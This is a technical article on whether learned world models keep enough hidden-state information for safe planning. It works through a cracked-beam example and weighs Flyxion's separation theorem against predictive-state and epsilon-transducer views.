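# Hidden state and the limits of predictive world models for safe planning

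## What a world model predicts and what it can leave out

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts future observations, internal states or outcomes, usually given the actions an agent takes. A robot arm can use one to compare several ways of reaching for a cup before it moves, and a car can use one to compare braking with swerving. A 2026 overview in Mint traces the idea to a 1943 book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and test hypotheses on it before trying them in reality. Engineers now train world models on video, robot recordings and game play.

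A planner can avoid only the dangers its model predicts, and some dangers leave no trace in the sensor data. The overview in Mint mentions a broken freezer at the back of a shop, where fish is rotting but the camera detects neither the fault nor the smell. A crack inside a beam is worse, because the beam can look and behave exactly like a sound one until someone puts too much weight on it. Whether prediction can support safe planning in such cases depends a good deal on what "prediction" covers.

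### The partially observed process

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in a state $s_t$, meaning everything about it that bears on what happens next. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t).$$

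The agent never receives the state itself. It receives an observation, such as a camera frame, whose distribution depends on the state:

$$o_t \sim O(s_t).$$

*Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the process this way, along with a reward function and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A hidden variable is a part of the state that the current observation does not reveal. A single photograph of a swinging pendulum does not show its speed, but a second photograph a moment later makes it possible to estimate the speed. The crack in the beam stays hidden however many photographs we take. The agent can use only its history, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. A policy is a rule $\pi(a \mid h)$ that chooses actions from the history. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the model's training data,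 so the data show only the results of the actions it chose.

Training data rarely include the true states, so *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) leaves the state out and treats the environment as a black box that takes in actions and puts out observations with probability $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. The history $h_t$ grows with every step, so a model has to compress it. An encoder $\phi$ turns the history into a latent state $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, and a second component predicts how the latent state changes under each action. The latent state need not correspond to the real state $s_t$.

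Take a builder with a large stock of beams. Inside 2% of them is a crack, and those beams look intact. The builder can put a light or a heavy load on any beam, with these results:

| Load | Intact beam (98%) | Cracked beam (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Light | stands, worth 50 | stands, worth 50 |
| Heavy | stands, worth 100 | collapses, costs 10,000 |

Under a light load, the two kinds of beam give the same pictures and the same payoff. Among 1,000 beams that have only carried light loads, about 20 would be cracked, and no analysis of the record could identify them. Putting one heavy load on each beam would show which ones are cracked, with a loss of 10,000 for each cracked beam found.

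### How a planner uses the model

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a typical planning loop, which they ran on robot arms in two laboratories. At each step the system encodes the current camera frame and a picture of the goal. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random. For each candidate the model predicts, one action after another, what the encoding of the camera frame would be at the end, and the score is the distance between that prediction and the encoding of the goal:

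$$\lVert \hat z_{t+T} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1 ,$$

where $T$ is the number of actions in the plan and a smaller distance is better. The best candidates set the mean and spread of the next batch. After a few rounds the planner settles on a sequence, the arm carries out the first action only, the camera takes a new frame, and the loop starts again.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing system that follows the same loop but uses a tree search instead of random batches. Each search simulated 800 continuations in board games and 50 in Atari games. The model's policy guided which moves the search tried, and the search scored continuations by the rewards the model predicted along the way together with its estimate of the total reward still to come.

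Some agents use a world model to train a policy in advance. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), trains a policy network on short trajectories generated by its world model, and the agent then takes its actions directly from that network without lookahead. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, points out that such a policy can retain the model's biases after it has stopped using the model.

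In all of these systems, the planner avoids a danger only if the forecast of it worsens the plan's score. If the encoder gives two beams the same latent state, their forecasts and scores will match under any given load, so the planner will treat them alike. A safety filter, which overrides a planned action when it predicts a violation, cannot tell the beams apart either if it reads the same latent state.

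### What each training objective keeps

So a good deal hangs on what gets into the latent state, and that depends on what the designers train the model to predict.

Dreamer predicts observations. Its loss function penalises errors in reconstructing the input image from the latent state, in predicting the reward, and in predicting whether the episode continues. Further terms train the predicted code and the code inferred from the next image to be closer to each other. Because of the reconstruction term, storing any visible detail in the latent state can reduce the loss, even the colour of the paint on a beam. One of the terms, with a tenth of the weight of the others, mildly counteracts this by training the codes to be easier to predict. Storing a fact that no image shows reduces the loss only if it helps to predict some later image, reward or ending.

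Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) predict embeddings, or encoded representations, of future or missing parts of the input without reconstructing pixels. The version in Assran and colleagues learns by predicting the embeddings of masked patches of video. They present it as an advantage that such a model can follow the path of a moving object and ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. The team first trained the encoder on over a million hours of internet video with no actions in it, then froze it and trained a predictor on top with less than 62 hours of robot recordings in which the actions were known. The information the encoder keeps was therefore fixed before training included any actions.

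A model trained to predict its own codes can fail because its encoder may output the same constant for every input. The next code is then perfectly predictable, and Ni and colleagues note that such a constant fully satisfies the latent-prediction condition. Practical systems need something extra to prevent this. V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and blocks the training signal from flowing into that copy.

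MuZero predicts rewards, its own policy, and values, which are the total reward still to come. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that its latent state need not match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The theory behind this is value equivalence. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines two models as equivalent, relative to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same results in the one-step calculation that adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes next. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the ability of such models to ignore details irrelevant to the task as an advantage, because it leaves a model of limited size more capacity for relevant ones.

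In the beam example, suppose the chosen policies place only light loads and the chosen value functions rate a cracked beam the same as an intact one. A model without cracks is then value-equivalent to the real world, because both return 50 for every beam. Adding a single policy that places heavy loads breaks the equivalence, though the paint is irrelevant with or without that policy.

In theory, the objectives can be ordered by strength. Ni and colleagues show that a representation good enough to predict the next observation and the expected reward, for every history and action, can also predict its own next code. They also show that a representation that predicts its own next code and the expected reward is good enough to compute optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states that sufficiency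 for prediction does not imply sufficiency for control. This is compatible with the results of Ni and colleagues because they require reward prediction, whereas Kim's proposition concerns a latent state that predicts observations and may drop distinctions on which the reward depends.

An experiment in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that what a model is trained to predict also matters in practice. In the simulator, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The researchers trained matched models and tested how well a linear read-out could recover each property from the latent state, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For stiffness, the score was −0.01 when a model received touch signals but did not have to predict them, 0.43 when it had to predict touch without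 receiving it, and 0.50 when it did both. So even when a model's input contains the relevant evidence, this read-out may be unable to recover the property from the latent state.

That is weaker than showing that the information is gone, because a linear read-out can miss information that the forecasts use. Drag was hard to read from the same family of models, yet their forecast glide distances shortened with drag at almost exactly the true rate.

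### Enough for the task, enough for safety

Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to choose between safe actions. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle that has dropped out of view. If the robot's latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it.

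A latent state is sufficient for a task if histories that share a code also share the actions that score well on that task. It is sufficient for safety if histories that share a code also share the actions that risk a violation, including actions the task seldom calls for. The two requirements coincide when the reward fully penalizes every accident and the task involves the dangerous actions. They differ when the reward leaves out the accident, or when the model only ever has to rate light loads.

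An agent's success at a task is also poor evidence that its world model is accurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) propose a strict standard for a "faithful" model of a deterministic environment. Each state must have its own code, and predicting the next code from the current one must give the same result as taking a real step in the environment and encoding the new state. They tested DreamerV3 and two other models on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. DreamerV3 and one of the others could earn high rewards even though their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps. They suggest that the policy and value networks may be compensating for a poor dynamics model. This would help the agent perform the task but would not make the model reliable for checking a new action.

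In the beam example, even a perfect encoder fails the requirement that no two states share a code, because both beams have the same history before any heavy load and identical inputs produce identical codes. The stiffness result was a different problem, where the inputs already contained the evidence and changing the training target made it readable.

### What can be reached from a state

The crack makes no difference to what anyone has observed. It makes a difference to what can happen next, and the reachable set is a way of writing that down. The reachable set of a state contains the outcomes that some available policy can bring about from it within a given number of steps:

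$$R_n(s) = \{\, y : \text{some policy } \pi \text{ gives } y \text{ a positive probability within } n \text{ steps of } s \,\}.$$

An intact beam will hold a single load, whether light or heavy, but a cracked beam will hold a light load and fall to the ground under a heavy one.

*Reality Is What Can Be Reached* (Flyxion, 2026), a self-published philosophical essay, builds an account of abstraction on this notion. It opens with the example of a microscopic crack that explains almost none of a bridge's behaviour to date. In the essay, a reachable set is always relative to the dynamics and the available actions. If the builder's crane could lift only light loads, both kinds of beam would have the same reachable set and the crack would be harmless. The set is also a property of the state, and the agent has only a history, so two beams with identical histories can have different reachable sets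 that the agent cannot tell apart.

### Three meanings of "the same observations"

It is easy to agree that the two beams "give the same observations" and to mean different things by it.

In the weakest sense, two states $s$ and $s'$ look the same if they produce the same current frame, $O(s) = O(s')$. If they also respond differently to the same action, researchers call this state aliasing. For example, a single frame of a pendulum can fit both a swing to the left and a swing to the right. The next frame usually shows the direction, so a model needs memory of earlier frames to tell the two states apart.

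Two states are passively equivalent if they give the same distribution of observations under one fixed policy:

$$P_\pi(o_{t+1}, o_{t+2}, \dots \mid s) = P_\pi(o_{t+1}, o_{t+2}, \dots \mid s').$$

The pendulum's two states fail this test as soon as the pendulum moves. The two beams pass it under the policy that always places a light load, however long the record grows, so neither a longer memory nor more data of the same kind helps tell the beams apart.

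The strongest meaning covers every action sequence. Two states are predictively equivalent if, for every number of steps $k$ and every choice of actions,

$$P(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+k} \mid s, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1}) = P(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+k} \mid s', a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1}).$$

The beams are not predictively equivalent, even though their frames so far are identical and their distributions under the light-load policy are the same. They fail the condition at $k = 1$, because under a heavy load the probability of observing a collapse is 0 for the intact beam and 1 for the cracked one.

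A model trained on the light-load record can therefore fit its data perfectly and still have no basis for predicting what a heavy load would do. Kim states the general result from causal inference that predicting observed transitions does not identify what would happen under other actions unless one adds assumptions or interventions. A record that includes heavy loads does not guarantee a correct answer either, because an unrecorded cause, or confounder, may have influenced which beams received them.

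There are three views on what follows for safe planning. The first is that a model can predict observations well and still merge states with different reachable sets, so safety needs a further requirement that keeps those states separate. The second is that prediction is enough if it covers every action sequence, because a hidden fact that changes no observation under any action cannot lead to an observable accident. The third is that the planner does not need to know which beam it has, because it can hold a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history, and choose the load with the best average outcome under that belief.

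## The case that predicting observations is not enough

Suppose the builder trains a world model on a record in which every beam carried a light load. The model turns what it has seen into a code $\phi$ and uses the code to forecast the next $k$ observations. If we score each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the lowest average error the model can reach equals the uncertainty about the future that the code leaves open:

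$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log q(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid \phi)\big] = H_\pi(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid \phi),$$

where $q$ is the forecaster and $\pi$ is the behaviour policy. Two passively equivalent states have the same future under $\pi$, so a code that separates them scores no better than a code that merges them. For the beams the error is zero either way, because a lightly loaded beam always stands. Training therefore gives the model no reason to keep track of cracks, and when space in the latent state is short it gives a mild reason not to. A planner that later considers a heavy load gets one forecast for both kinds of beam, although only one kind can collapse.

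Adding the action as an input does not cure this by itself. *AnyGoal* (2026) writes out what a record from a single policy contains, which is an average over the actions that policy tends to choose:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. If the policy nearly always picks the same action, a network can fit the record by learning this average and ignoring the action it receives. After a thousand light loads, such a network may well forecast "stands" for a heavy one. Models with no action input average over behaviours by construction, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives that as the reason they are of limited use for planning. A survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), likewise concludes that passive video leaves hidden state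 and physical causes underdetermined, and that most of the remedies need data with interventions.

### Flyxion's separation theorem

*Against Latent Fundamentalism*, by the independent researcher Flyxion, gives the fullest statement of the argument. It disputes the claim, common among advocates of JEPA models, that codes learned by predicting masked video are good enough for planning and safe action. The paper is self-published and was not peer reviewed, so its proofs need checking, and some have gaps.

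The paper compares two equivalence relations. Observational equivalence, $s \sim_O s'$, is what the previous section called passive equivalence. Interventional equivalence, $s \sim_I s'$, requires that every policy leads to the same places from both states:

$$\{y : s \xrightarrow{\pi,h} y\} = \{y : s' \xrightarrow{\pi,h} y\} \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\; h \le H,$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of available policies, $H$ is the planning horizon and the arrow means that policy $\pi$ leads from the first state to the second in $h$ steps. The separation theorem states that the first relation does not imply the second.

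One counterexample is enough to prove that predicting observations does not suffice for safe planning. Flyxion uses a cracked beam, which produces the same observations as an intact one under normal loads but can collapse under a heavier load.

A second example illustrates the idea with only four states. Two starting states emit the same observation, and one action leads from the first to safety and from the second to danger. As written, the proof fails if this is the only action, because every policy must take it and the next observation then reveals the starting state. Adding a second action, "wait", which leaves both states unchanged, fixes the proof, because a policy that always waits never gets an observation that distinguishes them.

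The theorem is correct, and rather easy. Flyxion likens it to the distinction between seeing and doing that the computer scientist Judea Pearl drew in causal inference. Its relevance to training is less clear, because Flyxion's encoder takes the full state as its input, whereas a real encoder gets only observations and past actions. In the four-state example, both starting states emit the same observation, so no encoder given only that observation could tell them apart, whatever its training objective. Penalising the encoder for merging cracked and intact beams would not help either, because nothing in its input would let it lower the penalty. *What Any Mind Must Preserve*, Flyxion's companion paper for general readers, accepts that planning with incomplete observations needs a version of the theory defined over beliefs.

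The paper reports no experiment. Its closest empirical case is Rao and colleagues' 2026 study of North American oaks, which found that wood growth stopped two to four months before photosynthesis did. Flyxion reads this as a natural instance of the theorem, because two trees with the same record of photosynthesis could grow by different amounts. But tree rings and sensors make growth observable too, and the example involves no choice of action. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than the theorem, that one measurement can be a poor stand-in for another.

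### Admissibility distortion

Flyxion calls an encoder admissible if it merges only states with the same reachable set, and measures departures from this by "admissibility distortion". Draw two states at random from those the agent encounters. If they have different codes, the pair counts as zero. If they share a code, it counts as the distance $d$ between their reachable sets:

$$D_A(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\phi(s)=\phi(s')}\, d(R(s), R(s'))\big] = P(\text{same code}) \times \mathbb{E}[\,d \mid \text{same code}\,].$$

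For the beams, let the reachable sets contain only the outcomes "stands" and "collapses", and let $d$ be 1 if two sets differ and 0 if they match. A camera gives every new beam the same code, so the first factor is 1. The second factor is the chance of drawing one cracked and one intact beam, $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0392$, so the distortion is also 0.0392.

Adding a scanner that flags half of the cracked beams and never flags an intact one halves the distortion, to 0.0196. Two random beams now share a code with probability $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.9802$, and when they do, their reachable sets differ with probability 0.02.

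Because distortion is the product of two factors, encoders with very different problems can have the same score. One encoder may merge half of all pairs, with reachable sets that differ by 0.02 on average, while another merges one pair in a hundred, with sets that differ completely. Both score 0.01. Flyxion points out that the first needs less compression and the second needs a targeted search for the few bad merges. Because distortion is averaged over encountered states, it also shrinks as the danger gets rarer. If one beam in a million were cracked, the camera's distortion would be about 0.000002, though each cracked beam would be as dangerous as before. An earlier version of the paper, dated June 14 (Flyxion, 2026), therefore also defines a worst-case distortion, which here stays at 1 however rare the cracks are.

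Nobody can compute the measure in general without knowing the dynamics, and Flyxion presents it as a target for research. It does suggest a test, which is to try the same actions on two states with the same code and see whether the outcomes diverge. If they do, the distortion is above zero, but matching outcomes are only weak evidence that it is zero. A builder who put heavy loads on 50 random pairs of beams would still have about a 14% chance of finding no pair with different outcomes, and a builder who tested with light loads would never find one.

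### One passive policy against every intervention

The theorem compares a single passive policy with all possible interventions, so it does not cover a model trained on varied actions. Flyxion concedes that agents that act and observe the outcomes "can in principle close the gap", but adds that this takes active exploration and "not self-supervised prediction". Exploration and self-supervised prediction are compatible, since a robot can explore and then train itself to predict its own recordings. Flyxion also claims that more data cannot close the gap, but this is true only if the extra data come from the same policy. The later version also lists predictive state representations, which forecast the results of many action sequences, among the methods that fall short, though the theorem does not cover them.

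Suppose the builder's record included heavy loads on randomly chosen beams. The model could then learn that 2% of beams collapse under such loads. If a sensor picked up a trace of the crack, keeping that trace in the code would now lower the prediction error. The same training objective would therefore favour recording cracks, which it did not before.

*FIRM-WM* (2026) describes training data of roughly this kind. The experimenters reset an environment to a recorded point, run one sequence of actions, then reset it to the same point and run another. Each reset restores every variable that the environment's interface lets them set. In a simulator where those variables include the crack, they could apply a light load to a beam, restore the beam and then apply a heavy load, though they could not restore a real beam after it collapsed.

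Passive data can also be enough under the theorem. Flyxion proves that observational equivalence guarantees equal reachable sets exactly when the observations determine every variable that affects what can be reached. This nearly restates the definition, but it identifies what an engineer needs to check before relying on a passive record.

This objection narrows the argument considerably, but the argument still applies to much of current practice. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes training on observations alone from training on recorded controls, and lists V-JEPA 2 among the systems that do the first and then the second. V-JEPA 2's designers froze its encoder before training included any actions. Kim notes that web video often does not show which action caused the change on screen. Variety in actions across a whole record is also not enough because, by the reasoning in *AnyGoal*,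 the record can still contain only one action in some kinds of state.

### Hidden differences that do not matter

Flyxion defines reachable sets over full states, which creates a problem with anything hidden and permanent. Suppose the factory stamps a different serial number on a steel bar inside each beam, where it affects nothing and no one will ever read it. Every state that can follow from a beam contains that beam's number, so the reachable sets of two beams have no state in common, and a code that merges the beams counts as distorted.

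Changing the distance measure does not help because, as Flyxion observes, every distance that is zero only for identical sets gives zero distortion in the same cases. Taken literally, the criterion requires an encoder to record every permanent hidden detail of the world, although it was meant to find the coarsest code that is safe to plan with.

The sets therefore have to contain outcomes that someone cares about, such as "stands" and "collapses" in the calculation above. Flyxion's June version partly addresses this with a weighted distortion, which multiplies each difference by its relevance to the task or to safety, so a serial number could have a weight of zero. Both repairs require a judgement about what matters, which undercuts Flyxion's claim to derive the criterion from planning alone, before any reward or preference.

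The repair also weakens Flyxion's conclusion that "better compressors are worse planners". Flyxion reaches it by showing that when an encoder merges more states than before, the distortion rises by exactly the expected difference between the newly merged pairs. Once the sets contain only outcomes, merging two intact beams with different serial numbers adds no distortion, so compression is harmful only when it merges states with different outcomes.

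### When the same action is best in both states

Flyxion's argument for keeping states distinct rests on the proposition that if two states have different reachable sets, their optimal policies differ for some task. To prove this, Flyxion picks an outcome $y$ that can be reached from $s$ but not from $s'$, and sets a penalty of zero for reaching $y$ and $M$ for any other outcome. The best policy from $s$ reaches $y$, but no policy from $s'$ can, and Flyxion concludes that the optimal policies differ.

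That does not follow, because every policy has cost $M$ from $s'$, so the policy that is best from $s$ is also optimal from $s'$. A planner that merged the two states and always headed for $y$ would act optimally from both.

The distinction matters only if the second state also offers a fallback that is lost when an attempt fails. For the cracked beam, that fallback is a light load, which would have earned 50. If a heavy load on an intact beam earned 40 instead of 100, a light load would be the best choice for every beam. Merging the beams would then not reduce the reward, even though the reachable sets and the distortion of 0.0392 would be unchanged.

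A measure based on decisions avoids this. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) judges a planner by its regret, the average gap between the expected utility of the best action for a scene and the expected utility of what the planner chooses:

$$\operatorname{Reg}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\mu(X, a^\star(X)) - \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid X)\,\mu(X,a)\Big],$$

where $\mu(x,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in scene $x$ and $a^\star(x)$ is the action with the highest expected utility there. With the original payoffs, a builder who could see the cracks would put heavy loads on intact beams and light loads on cracked ones, and would earn $0.98 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 50 = 99$ per beam. A builder who puts a light load on everything earns 50, a regret of 49 if the scene $X$ includes the crack. If $X$ is only a photograph, the light load is already the best choice for that scene and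 the regret is zero. The 49 is the price of the missing sensor, and a better planner could not recover any of it from the photographs.

The scanner halved the distortion without a matching fall in regret. About 1% of the beams it does not flag are still cracked, so a heavy load on an unflagged beam would lose about 2 on average, while a light load would gain 50. The builder should therefore keep using light loads everywhere, which means the scanner does not raise the builder's payoff.

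There is also a gap in the other direction, because two states can have the same possible outcomes but require different actions to reach them. A concrete beam with its steel near one face is strong only when that face is at the bottom. Two such beams can look alike but have their steel near opposite faces. Each can hold a heavy load or collapse, depending on which way up the builder lays it, so their sets of outcomes are equal and merging them adds no distortion. But to hold the load, the two beams must be laid opposite ways up.

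Flyxion claims to prove that two states with equal reachable sets are interventionally equivalent. The proof pools the outcomes of all policies, which discards the information about which policy led to which outcome. An appendix on random dynamics compares the two states policy by policy, which would distinguish these two beams.

### What survives

A narrower claim remains that does not depend on the faulty proofs. If two states look alike under the policy that produced the training data, then accurate prediction on those data is no evidence that the model can tell them apart. That is dangerous when the states require different actions and the wrong one is harmful, both of which are true of the beams.

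The claim is not that prediction itself causes the failure. In the beam case, neither the sensors nor the record contains any trace of the crack, so any other objective trained on the same data would fail too. In the stiffness experiment described earlier, the input did contain the evidence, and a different prediction target helped. In both cases, a monitor that reads only the merged code has the same problem.

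### Good forecasts with misleading distances

A planner can also fail when its model gives every relevant state a different code. Many planners, including the one in V-JEPA 2, score a plan by the distance between the predicted final code and the goal's code. If a wall separates a position from the goal, the two can still have codes that are close together, and the planner will then treat that position as close to the goal. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a latent shortcut.

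They trace it to two mismatches between training and use. The first is that a model trained to predict a single step has to feed its own forecasts back in when it plans, so errors build up. If each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and can magnify the error it receives by a factor $L$, the error after $K$ steps can be as large as $\epsilon(1 + L + \dots + L^{K-1})$. With $L = 1.2$ and ten steps, this is about $26\epsilon$. The second is that the straight-line distance between codes is the same in both directions, although reaching a place can be harder than coming back from it. This distance also ignores how many steps the agent has left.

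Their method, RC-aux, adds a training signal for each. The first trains the model to forecast several steps ahead from its own earlier forecasts. The second trains a small classifier to predict whether one code can be reached from another within $h$ steps. The labels come from recorded trajectories. If the agent got from one frame to another in 20 steps, the pair counts as reachable for $h = 25$ and unreachable for $h = 10$. Frames from different trajectories count as unreachable. During planning, the classifier can also be used to favor plans that pass through a point from which it predicts the goal is reachable in the remaining steps.

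Li and colleagues added RC-aux to LeWorldModel, a small JEPA-style model, and compared the result with a copy that had extra training but no RC-aux. Each version attempted 250 episodes of each of five simulated tasks. With RC-aux, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6% on Wall, where the agent has to get around an obstacle, and from 88.8% to 98.0% on a task with two rooms. It rose by three to four points on a reaching task and a cube-moving task, but results on those two varied by more than that between groups of episodes. On Push-T, a pushing task, it fell from 91.2% to 90.8%.

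With the classifier switched off during planning, the contribution of each training signal becomes visible:

| Training | Two rooms | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training only | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Forecasts several steps ahead | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Reachability labels | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Both | 93.2% | 74.8% |

In the two rooms, nearly all of the gain came from the reachability labels. On Wall, longer forecasts alone accounted for 16.8 of the 22 points gained, so much of the improvement there came from more prediction, of a kind closer to what planning requires. DINO-WM, a larger model that uses a pretrained image encoder and no reachability labels, reportedly scores 96% on Wall, but Li and colleagues took that figure from earlier work and did not rerun the model under their own protocol.

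Tan and colleagues found a related gap in their pushing simulator. They froze a trained model, fitted new forecasting components to its codes, and tested how well each component predicted the difference between the effects of two actions. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no effect, a component trained to match future codes had an error of 0.34, while one trained directly on the difference in the object's movement had an error of 0.19. Giving the first component the true physical properties barely improved it. The codes contained information that the first component did not use, so distinguishing between states is not sufficient for good planning either.

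RC-aux would not find the crack. Its labels reflect the routes in the data, and Li and colleagues caution that they can miss shorter ones. No beam collapses in a record of light loads, so RC-aux would label no pair of frames "collapse reachable". Adding film of one beam collapsing would not fix this, because the method labels frames from different trajectories as unreachable from each other, so it would treat every other beam as safe from that collapse.

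## The case that predictions for every action are enough

The natural reply to Flyxion is that the world model should predict more. If it predicts the observations that would follow every possible sequence of actions, its predictions will reflect the crack, because some beams would collapse under a heavy load. On this view, the separation theorem shows a difference between two kinds of prediction, and predictions for every action sequence are enough for safe planning.

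### A state made of predictions

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) uses predictions as the state itself. A test is a sequence of actions, each paired with an observation. The prediction for a test is the probability that those observations occur, in that order, if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of tests whose current probabilities determine the probability of every other test. The agent keeps track of the probabilities of the listed tests and does not have to assume cracks or anything else hidden.

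Their example is a row of five positions with a marker on one of them. The action "float" moves the marker one place to the left or right at random, and at either end of the row it may stay put. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The display always shows 0, except that a reset shows 1 if the marker was already at the right-hand end. The chance of passing each test depends on how many floats the agent has made since the last reset:

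| Test | 0 floats | 1 float | 2 floats | 3 floats | 4 floats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float, see 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reset, see 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Float, see 0, then reset, see 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

An agent that only floats always sees 0, so all five positions are passively equivalent under that policy, like the beams under light loads. A reset distinguishes the right-hand end from the other positions. The reset test alone can't serve as a state, because its probability is the same after one float as after two, even though the forecasts differ a step later. The longer test distinguishes those two cases, and the probabilities of the two tests together determine the probabilities of all other tests.

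For the beams, one number is enough:

| Test | New beam | After holding a light load | After holding a heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, stands | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy load, collapses | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

Littman and colleagues also prove that if a process with $n$ hidden states generates the observations, an agent needs at most $n$ tests, and none of them has to be longer than $n$ steps. Each test has a probability from each hidden state, which gives a list of $n$ numbers. If that list is a weighted sum of the lists for tests already chosen, the new test adds no information. Because each list has $n$ numbers, the search can find at most $n$ tests that add information before it has to stop.

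It follows that if some sequence of actions would make two situations look different, then some sequence of at most $n$ steps would too. This is reassuring only when $n$ is small. Modeling a fault that appears at the thousandth load takes about a thousand hidden states just to count the loads.

The proof also starts from a process whose hidden states and dynamics are known. Littman and colleagues left finding good tests from data to later work, and they noted that actions make this harder because the recorded outcomes depend on the behaviour that produced them.

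### Equal forecasts give equal costs

The main argument for this view is a short proof. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ that are predictively equivalent, and let the agent follow the same plan $\mu$ after either of them. The plan may branch, as in "if the beam creaks, take the load off", so it chooses each action from what the agent has seen and done since time $t$. Write $e_i$ for those events up to step $i$. The probability of a particular run of actions and observations over the next $k$ steps is

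$$P_\mu(a_{t:t+k-1}, o_{t+1:t+k} \mid h) = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \mu(a_{t+i} \mid e_i)\; \times\; \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} P(o_{t+i+1} \mid h, e_i, a_{t+i}).$$

The first product contains only the plan's action probabilities, so it is the same after $h$ and $h'$. Later actions cannot change earlier observations, so the second product equals $P(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid h, a_{t:t+k-1})$, which is also the same for both histories by predictive equivalence. Every run therefore has the same probability after $h$ as after $h'$, and any cost we compute from the observations and actions has the same average, worst case and chance of exceeding a limit.

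The same proof works for two hidden states in place of two histories. So if some plan would lead to different observed harm from two hidden states, some fixed sequence of actions must also lead to different observations from them.

Two new beams have the same history, so the correct forecast for both is a 2% chance of collapse under a heavy load, even if only one is cracked. That forecast is good enough to plan with. A heavy load is worth $0.98 \times 100 - 0.02 \times 10{,}000 = -102$ on average, against 50 for a light one, so the planner sticks to light loads without knowing which beams are cracked. Giving both beams the same code did no harm here. The model trained on light loads went wrong because it had not learned the 2% chance of collapse.

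The proof applies to true probabilities, though, and does not show how to obtain them. The builder cannot learn the 2% from light loads. Someone must have broken some beams, or know from another source how often beams are cracked.

### How much a model can forget

If predictions for every action are enough, a model can discard whatever does not affect them. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) show how much can be discarded for processes without actions. They put two histories in the same group, called a causal state, if both give the same distribution over all possible futures. They prove that causal states predict as well as the complete history does, and that any other grouping that predicts equally well must subdivide them, apart from histories with zero probability. Causal states therefore use the least memory possible without losing accuracy.

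Shalizi and Crutchfield call a state "causal" only in the sense that it always has the same distribution of successors, and their definition involves no interventions. A record of only light loads has a single causal state, because every beam always stands. The theory therefore implies, as Flyxion claims, that the best compressed predictor of a passive record can leave out the crack.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply the same construction with actions included. They consider a tester who wants to try out an AI agent before its release, using a simulated world that takes little compute to run. They group histories that lead to the same predictions for every sequence of future actions. The resulting model, called the ε-transducer, is the smallest whose state contains only information from the past, and it is unique apart from the labels on its states. Any larger model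 of this kind reduces to it once the tester merges states that behave alike. No agent, however clever, could tell the compressed world from the full one using only its own inputs and outputs.

In the beam example, the smallest model has a state for an untested beam, one for a beam that has held a heavy load, and one for a collapsed beam. It has no state for a cracked beam. These three states are enough to choose a load but not to explain a collapse afterwards. Rosas and colleagues describe models for that purpose, which infer earlier states from later outcomes. Such a model of the beams would trace a collapse back to a crack that was there from the start.

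Some worlds have even smaller models if the tester allows some "probabilities" to be negative. These models still give the right forecasts, but no one can sample their hidden trajectories or easily interpret their states. Rosas and colleagues call this a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. It matters for safety because an inspector may want to examine a model's states as well as its forecasts.

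Two worlds that an agent can't tell apart can still differ in ways that affect people. Suppose a robot's work fills the next room with gas, and none of its sensors ever registers this. The smallest model of the robot's observations leaves out the gas, even though people in that room would notice it. Rosas and colleagues allow the outcomes to include a reward signal, but this fixes the problem only if the reward depends on the gas.

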